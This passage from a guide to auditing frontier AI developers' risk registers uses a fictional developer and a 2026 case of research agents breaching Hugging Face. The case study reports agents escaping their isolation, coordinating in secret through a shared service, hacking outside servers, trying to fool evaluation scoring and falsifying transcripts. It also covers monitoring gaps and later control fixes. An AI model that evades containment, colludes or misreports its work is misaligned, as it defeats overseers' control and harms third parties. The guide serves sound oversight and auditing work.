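For each event, the auditor compares saved copies of the register from before and after, and checks that the owner either changed the relevant entry or gave a dated reason for leaving it alone. The incident file should also contain enough facts for the owner to judge the event. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to answer questions such as which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies colluded, and whether the planned countermeasures would address the root cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so the owner should make a provisional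 change to the entry first and correct it later.

### Fourteen events at the fictional developer

Suppose the auditor reads 140 records from May to August 2026 and compares them with the register at the end of November, giving the company at least three months to respond to each. Fourteen events required a review, and five of them led to a changed entry.

| Source | Records read | Called for a review | Changed an entry |
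|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and outage logs | 70 | 5 | 1 |
| Evaluation reports | 24 | 4 | 3 |
| Outside findings | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Staff reports | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 14 | 5 |

The company left its register unchanged after five of 14 important events, or 36%. If these events are typical of the company, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate is about 16% to 61%. The auditor can say that the company often leaves its register unchanged after important events, but not that it does so most of the time. With ten times as many events and the same rate, the interval would shrink to about 28% to 44%.

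Comparisons within the sample are weaker still. Three of the four evaluation reports led to changes, as did two of the ten other events. This difference is not enough to conclude that the company listens to its testers and ignores its staff. If the five changes had been distributed at random among the 14 events, at least three would have gone to evaluation reports about one time in ten.

The five changes to the register took 6, 11, 19, 34 and 75 days, with a median of 19 days. This median excludes the nine events that led to no change, which made up most of the sample.

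The auditor then reads the individual cases. Two of the five changes only entered a new test score, so the auditor asks whether the owner also reconsidered the likelihood. Of the nine events that led to no change in the register, two have a sensible reason recorded in the minutes and the other seven have no explanation.

Six of the nine unchanged events concerned either loss of control or agents acting together. The owner of the loss-of-control risk lacks the authority to act on it, and the register has no entry for agents acting together. One of the six, the break-in at Hugging Face, is more useful to the directors than the 36% figure. The fictional developer runs several hundred agents at once in its own hacking tests, and nobody there asked whether the same thing could happen.

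### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the problem began. In May and June 2026 the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents in isolated virtual computers, and many were not permitted to use the internet or contact each other. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in an internal service that supplied software to the agents. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

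In July OpenAI tested one of these research models and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may have no solution. Agents that were stuck rebuilt the message board, regained internet access and began looking for help on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

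Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings before the break-in.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was |
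| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using the software service as a message board and to move around the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage revealed that agents had gained administrator access to the service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |

The break-in started 46 days after the first of these warnings, 14 days after the second and six days after the third. A quarterly review could easily have missed all three. Even an ad hoc audit, which takes six to eight weeks, would have been too slow for the last two.

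OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The second is the fairer judgement, at least for late May, because it takes no hindsight to see that an agent on the internet without permission is a failure of containment.

The decision of 27 June is easier to defend. On-call staff had to decide whether to halt a test. Halting it would have been expensive, and they saw no damage outside the company. But nobody seems to have checked whether the company's assumptions about isolated agents were still true, which would have been easier. A company should need much less evidence to review a register entry than to stop a test, and someone other than the on-call engineer should do the review.

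### METR's findings

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI independently investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

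METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Many had already worked out the answers by a shortcut but wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had found them, so they looked for a way to fool that check.

This finding affects how a register entry should be worded. If the entry says that agents may steal answers, the obvious control is to secure the answers. An entry saying that agents may interfere with how people judge them also requires the company to protect its scoring system and records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Any entry that lists "staff review the transcripts" as a control therefore needs rechecking, even if it has nothing to do with hacking.

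The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents METR investigated did in July, but it can't show whether the warnings in May and June should have changed OpenAI's list of risks.

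### What OpenAI had listed beforehand

Outsiders can check only the frameworks that OpenAI has published. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts severe risks into tracked categories and research categories. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each has capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. Research categories have no such thresholds. They are areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, and they include long-range autonomy and "undermining safeguards".

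The July incident falls partly into each class. The agents' hacking ability belongs to a tracked category. Their decision to use it against OpenAI's controls without instruction is closest to undermining safeguards, which is only a research category. No heading in either class refers to agents that cooperate across separate runs. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework does include loss of control.

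OpenAI had therefore thought of the general danger, but the older framework set no threshold for it. An auditor would have had to ask what the company was required to do if the behaviour appeared in a test.

Monitoring shows the same pattern. OpenAI already used automated systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring gap thus came from a mistaken risk assessment, the sort of error a review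 after the May warning could have corrected.

### New controls and an old list of risks

OpenAI responded with a long series of changes. Sorting them by what they altered shows an imbalance.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| August | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Controls, temporarily |
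| August | Monitoring of all training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Controls |
| August | Work on a protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour, with rules on who can stop a run | Controls and ownership |
| 7 August to 1 September | The upcoming model Astra moved from possibly to definitely "Critical" for cybersecurity | A score |
| 28 September | First guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments about the risk of a training run | Method |
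| October and November | Offline training environments, automatic stops, and a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds | Controls |
| Announced in August | A rewritten Preparedness Framework | Possibly the list of risks |

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

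There is also some evidence that OpenAI now reacts differently. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, whereas a similar discovery in May had not stopped the work. The September event also means that the first round of new controls had not closed every route. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, lists further weaknesses that the company's own models found when it set them to attack the new defences, including ways to communicate across isolated tasks. An auditor can trace each of these weaknesses as a new test result.

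The list of risks has changed much less, at least in public. In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they work in, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety cases, and by early December there was no sign of a published replacement. The closest thing to a new item is in the escalation protocol, which includes unauthorised coordination between agents or runs among the behaviours that may trigger a response. But the protocol lists these behaviours for responders and does not give the risk an owner, a score or a threshold.

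Adding a control without a new register entry may be enough for a while, since the control reduces the risk whether or not anyone records it. But someone who later wants to relax an expensive control will find no entry explaining why the company needs it. A broad entry also prompts staff to look for the same danger elsewhere. The American agencies' guidance has a similar gap, since none of its ten headings mentions updating the list of risks, although one calls for stronger containment before work resumes.

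### When evidence does change a rating or a category

By contrast, evidence changed OpenAI's rating of Astra very quickly. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that results from the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out critical capabilities. By 1 September it had run more tests and made Astra its first model rated Critical, as *Path to Astra* explains.

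Astra's results fitted a category that already had a threshold and a required response, so the company only had to decide whether the model had crossed that threshold. No threshold covered the message board, and six months after an internal team first noticed it, the framework that might cover it had still not appeared. This difference is a plausible explanation for how the company handled the two cases, although two cases at one company can't prove a rule, and the Hugging Face attack had made everyone more alert by August. It suggests that auditors should look hardest at events that staff had trouble classifying. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

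In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a capability with its own threshold, and said that this built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. That research may have prompted the addition, but so may the EU's code of practice, which had named harmful manipulation as a compulsory risk two months earlier. The same doubt applies to the additions that Anthropic and Meta made in 2026. An auditor inside any of these companies could resolve it by asking for the first proposal to add the category and checking what it cites.

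Published safety cases could make such tracing easier. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes an argument built on nine pathways to harm, with a couple of pages on why the risk from each was low. After any new incident, a reader can check which pathway it fits and re-examine the argument that the risk from that pathway was low. If the incident fits none of the nine, the list needs another pathway.

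### What hospitals, airlines and chemical plants learn from near misses

Researchers in older industries seem to have rarely measured how often an incident report changes a risk assessment. They have studied the steps before and after this one, with mostly discouraging results.

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients in a sample of Medicare cases. The events that staff did report led to few changes in hospital policy or practice. Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues (2007) found similar underreporting when they compared the notes of 1,006 admissions to one British hospital with its reporting system. The two sources together revealed 324 safety incidents, and the reporting system contained 54 (17%) of them. It contained six of the 110 admissions in which a patient came to harm.

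Aviation partly deserves its better reputation. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that an airline's safety improved after accidents, both its own and other companies'. Safety also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of danger. Dillon and Tinsley's earlier experiments (2008) suggest a reason. People who knew about a near miss tended to make riskier choices than people who did not, apparently because they took the good outcome as a sign of safety.

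The events at OpenAI fit this closely. In June the agents had visibly broken the rules, but nothing bad had happened, so the test continued. After the Hugging Face incident, which had a named victim, the company reorganised much of its research. An auditor should therefore give special weight to near misses that looked harmless, and check whether anyone recorded what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

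James Phimister and colleagues (2003) drew on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical industry plants to describe near-miss management as seven stages, from noticing an event to completing the remedy. A report can be lost at any stage. If each stage passes on 90% of what it receives, only about 48% of near misses get through all seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The fictional developer's 36% could therefore come from small losses at several stages rather than from one negligent department, and the auditor should find out where each of the seven unexplained events stopped.

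### Missing reports, publicity and the last disaster

The 36% covers only recorded events. If the developer's records were as incomplete as those of the hospital in Sari's study, about 80 events would have occurred, not 14, and the unrecorded ones can't have changed the register. A company that discourages reporting might even score higher, because the few events that still get reported are too serious to ignore.

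AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because their agents leave transcripts. After the July incident, OpenAI searched millions of past runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The evidence had existed for weeks before anyone counted the cases. An auditor can ask for a similar search of a random sample of old transcripts to see how many near misses never reached the incident log. METR found falsified transcripts, which is a reason to check some of the sample against network records.

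Outside auditors have a harder task. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public knows of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting does not fill the gap. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold, so an auditor who asked OpenAI only for the incidents it had to report to California would not have been told about it. Public incident databases are also biased towards what journalists cover. The number of known incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that discloses 20 incidents may just be more honest than one that discloses none.

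A company can also fit its register too closely to the most recent event. British planners did this when they based the scenario for a new disease on the SARS outbreak. An AI developer could do it by writing the entry "Agents use a shared software service to attack a website." The entry would be accurate but almost useless, because the next group of agents may use another route for another purpose. A simple test is to change one detail of the incident at a time, such as the channel, goal or victim, and see whether the entry still applies.

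New controls need the same test. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour in old runs, so the result may be weak evidence that they would catch a different kind. In an account of models that work on long tasks, OpenAI describes a broader check. It recreated several situations where a model had misbehaved and ran them again with new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. Replaying old incidents is a sound way to check whether a known problem has come back. To test for unprecedented problems, the company would have to include situations that the monitor's designers had never seen.

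## Grading the gaps and wording the audit conclusion

The auditor of the fictional developer has dozens of findings, including a missing entry on power centralization and 41 review dates that one account changed in six minutes. Directors can't act on all of them at once, so the auditor has to grade them and then decide how strong a conclusion they support.

### Grading a missing entry

A missing entry has no score, so the auditor starts with the worst harm the missing scenario could plausibly cause. Likelihood should count for less at this stage, because nobody at the company has estimated it.

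The auditor then checks whether the company has controls that would work against the hazard even though the register omits it. A tested control can lower the grade, but one that merely sounds relevant should not. The auditor also needs to know why the hazard is missing. The company may never have thought of it, may have considered and dropped it, or may have recorded it and later lost it.

| Missing entry | Worst plausible harm | Existing controls | How the company missed it | Grade |
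|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agents from several companies bring down a payment system | National damage | None; the company tests agents one at a time | Recorded in 2025, then lost when two entries were merged | Critical |
| A small group uses exclusive access to a model to seize control of a state | National and perhaps irreversible | Access logs, which senior executives can switch off | Never came up | Critical |
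| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Mass casualties | The filter for biological and chemical requests, which also blocked nuclear ones in tests | Staff assumed that the chemical entry covered them | Major, reduced from critical |
| Large-scale manipulation of voters | Serious, partly reversible | A ban in the terms of use, untested | Never came up | Major |

The crosswalk showed that whole kinds of catastrophe are absent from the register, which suggests a fault in the search for risks. If the nuclear entry were the only omission, adding it would be enough, but adding all four missing entries would not correct the search. The auditor should report the fault as a separate finding and grade it at least as high as the worst gap it produced, since it has probably produced others that the audit did not find.

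### Findings about process and findings about results

A company can reach the right answer by a poor method. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%.

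METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It also found that Anthropic had omitted a path to harm in which AI could speed up AI research dangerously before automating all of it.

METR graded this omission "significant", which on its scale means an issue creates real uncertainty without changing the report's main conclusion. A "critical" issue would probably change the conclusion. This scale suits a document written to support one conclusion, but a risk register isn't written that way, so an auditor has to grade its gaps by the harm they could hide.

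Agreement about one model is also a poor guide to the next. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

In an audit of completeness, the auditor can reach a good or bad finding about process, for example by confirming that a hazard study took place before release or showing that it didn't. For results, the auditor can prove that the register has gaps but not that it has none.

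### How much assurance to offer

Gomez and colleagues define assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. The international standard ISAE 3000, which covers assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts, distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, practitioners gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and they state their conclusion positively ("in our opinion, the company followed its method"). For limited assurance, they do less work and state that nothing came to their attention to suggest a serious fault.

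An auditor can realistically give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as whether each of the 24 MIT subdomains has either an entry or a written reason for its absence. The auditor may be able to give only limited assurance on the quality of a search. Neither level suits the claim that no catastrophic risk is missing. "Nothing came to our attention" would be true even after a cursory audit, so readers also need to know how thoroughly the auditor looked.

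In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which mainly measure how much an auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For risk identification, the levels would probably support conclusions like these.

| Level | Basis of the audit | Possible conclusion about risk identification |
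|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | For this model, the documents the company supplied describe a search for risks |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Interviews and internal records support the company's account of its search, and these gaps remain |
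| 3 (not yet feasible) | Fewer assumptions; the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The search covered every relevant part of the company |
| 4 (not yet feasible) | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception | The company is not hiding a risk it knows about |

Even level 4 would not establish that the register is complete, because it deals with deception, and a company can overlook a hazard without deceiving anyone.

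Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour of AI systems, information security, and emergent social phenomena such as addiction to AI. All the gaps in the fictional register would fit these categories with some stretching, but almost anything would. An auditor therefore still needs a more detailed list. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope when new issues come up, which is more useful for finding gaps.

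### What OpenAI's embedded assessors examine

The four outside organisations in OpenAI's November 2026 pilot have more access than most outsiders, but their published tasks concern models and safeguards rather than the company's list of risks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of OpenAI's description of the pilot, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) add details.

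| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it |
| Goodfire | Researchers analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff |
| METR | Staff look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed; a test of monitoring is also planned |
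| Transluce | Staff spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation |

METR and Transluce could still uncover a missing risk. METR sets its own priorities within the selected run, so it might find a behaviour that fits none of OpenAI's categories. Transluce may notice that the tests leave out a type of behaviour. But neither task would reveal whether OpenAI has overlooked a danger from, say, a government that uses a perfectly obedient model.

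Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. This makes the results easy to interpret, but like an audit plan based on the register, it can miss hazards the developer hasn't thought of, because the developer makes no claims about them. A developer could partly fix this by adding a claim about how it searched for risks, which an assessor could then test.

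Restrictions on talking to staff would be a bigger problem for a register audit than for a model test, because only an employee may know about an unlisted hazard. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with employees who contact it but are not on an approved list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

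By early December the scope was in dispute. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, an audit report should describe both what the auditors agreed to examine and what they actually examined.

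### Two conclusions for the fictional developer

An auditor who wanted to please the company could write this:

> We have reviewed the company's risk register. All 60 entries have a named owner and a score, and the company has done a formal hazard study of its newest model. In our opinion, the register is complete.

The first two sentences are true, which makes the third more persuasive than it should be. Two owners of catastrophic risks lack the authority to act, and the hazard study took place after the release was approved. Filling in a field or finishing a study also doesn't show that nothing is missing. The conclusion gives no scope, date or standard of comparison, so nobody could prove it wrong without arguing about what "complete" means.

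A better conclusion is longer. Suppose the developer has signed the EU's code, the audit took 50 working days, and the register covers 21 of the 32 scenarios that two independent teams found.

> We examined whether the company's risk register of 30 November 2026 covers catastrophic risks from every model the company trains, tests or releases. In our opinion, it does not. Of the eight subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository that we had marked as potentially catastrophic, four have no entry: large-scale influence and surveillance, loss of human agency, power centralization, and multi-agent risks. The register also omits risks from radiological and nuclear weapons, which the EU code requires the company to assess. We consider the company's search for new hazards inadequate. It studied its newest model only after approving the release, and 212 of the 240 rows in the worksheet repeated an earlier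 one. Of 14 recorded events that called for a review of the register, seven led to no change and no explanation. We spent 50 working days on this audit. Two teams working separately listed 32 catastrophic scenarios, 11 of which have no entry. We had no specialist with clearance to examine biological scenarios in detail. We do not know how many other risks are missing. This conclusion no longer applies once the company starts using a more capable model or gives an existing one access to new systems.

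Directors can act on this version, and critics can check it. Its last paragraph follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically if an important assumption fails. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

METR's recent reports include similar statements of their limits. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with the exact dates of the assessment and a statement on whether redacted information affected its conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures let readers see how much they are taking on trust, although they still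 can't check the redacted evidence.

An auditor can also hedge too much. If the sample conclusion had opened with three paragraphs explaining that no one can know every risk, a busy director might never have reached the part about the missing entries.

### When management rejects a finding

Management may refuse to add an entry for power centralization on the grounds that it is a matter for governments. The IIA's Standard 11.5, on communicating the acceptance of risks, applies if the head of internal audit concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation is willing to tolerate. The head of internal audit must first discuss the matter with senior management and, if that does not resolve it, take it to the board, but is not responsible for resolving the risk itself.

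This rule is hard to apply to a missing entry. It assumes that the company has decided how much risk it tolerates, but the frameworks that Collman and colleagues studied stated no such limit. It also assumes that someone accepted the risk, but a manager who calls a risk irrelevant has not formally accepted it.

Management has to take a position when it writes down why it excluded a risk. If it argues that the risk is out of scope, the auditor can compare this with the scope in the company's policy. If it argues that the scenario is impossible, the auditor can ask for evidence. But if management actually recognizes the risk and has chosen to live with it, the risk belongs in the register, because knowingly keeping a risk is a form of treatment.

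The board should see the auditor's finding and management's reason side by side, in their original wording. This matters most when the chief executive rejected the finding and strongly influences the board. Outside assessors also need a way to reach the board. For example, Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

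Management may instead accept a finding and fix the problem before the report comes out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a company could use the time to add register entries that contain only a title and then receive a report that lists no gaps.

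METR handled this well in its review of the automation section in Anthropic's February report. It published its original review, METR (2026), alongside an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can see that the original review listed one more significant issue than the update. Anthropic had written that no survey participant believed the model met the threshold, although one participant had never directly answered the question. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

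### Whether a clean opinion could do harm

If an audit finds no serious gaps, the directors may feel that the search is over. To see how far a clean result should reassure them, suppose they start out thinking there is a 60% chance that the register lacks a serious risk, and the audit would find such a gap half the time. After a clean result, the chance is still 43%:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43

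For unprecedented hazards, the audit might find only one gap in five. If it found none, the chance that the register has such a gap would fall only from 60% to about 55%. Directors who cut the search budget because of that result would be making a mistake, and the company could end up less safe than without the audit.

A clean opinion also has commercial value. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win customers, obtain insurance and defend themselves in court. Those benefits give a company a reason to commission an audit, but it could lose them if its staff find a new catastrophic risk a month after the audit.

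On the other hand, Brundage and colleagues argue that the prospect of an independent review may encourage companies to invest in better safeguards earlier. If auditors never gave a good result, careful companies would get no credit for their work. We can only guess how these effects balance out at AI developers.

Auditors can keep much of the benefit by giving clean opinions only on narrow claims, such as whether the register matches a named list or how a search was conducted. They can attach the questions they could not answer and ask the board to fund the next search before it publishes the result. They should not penalise a company for adding risks after the audit, because a register that gains two well-described catastrophic entries in the following quarter is usually a sign that people are still looking.
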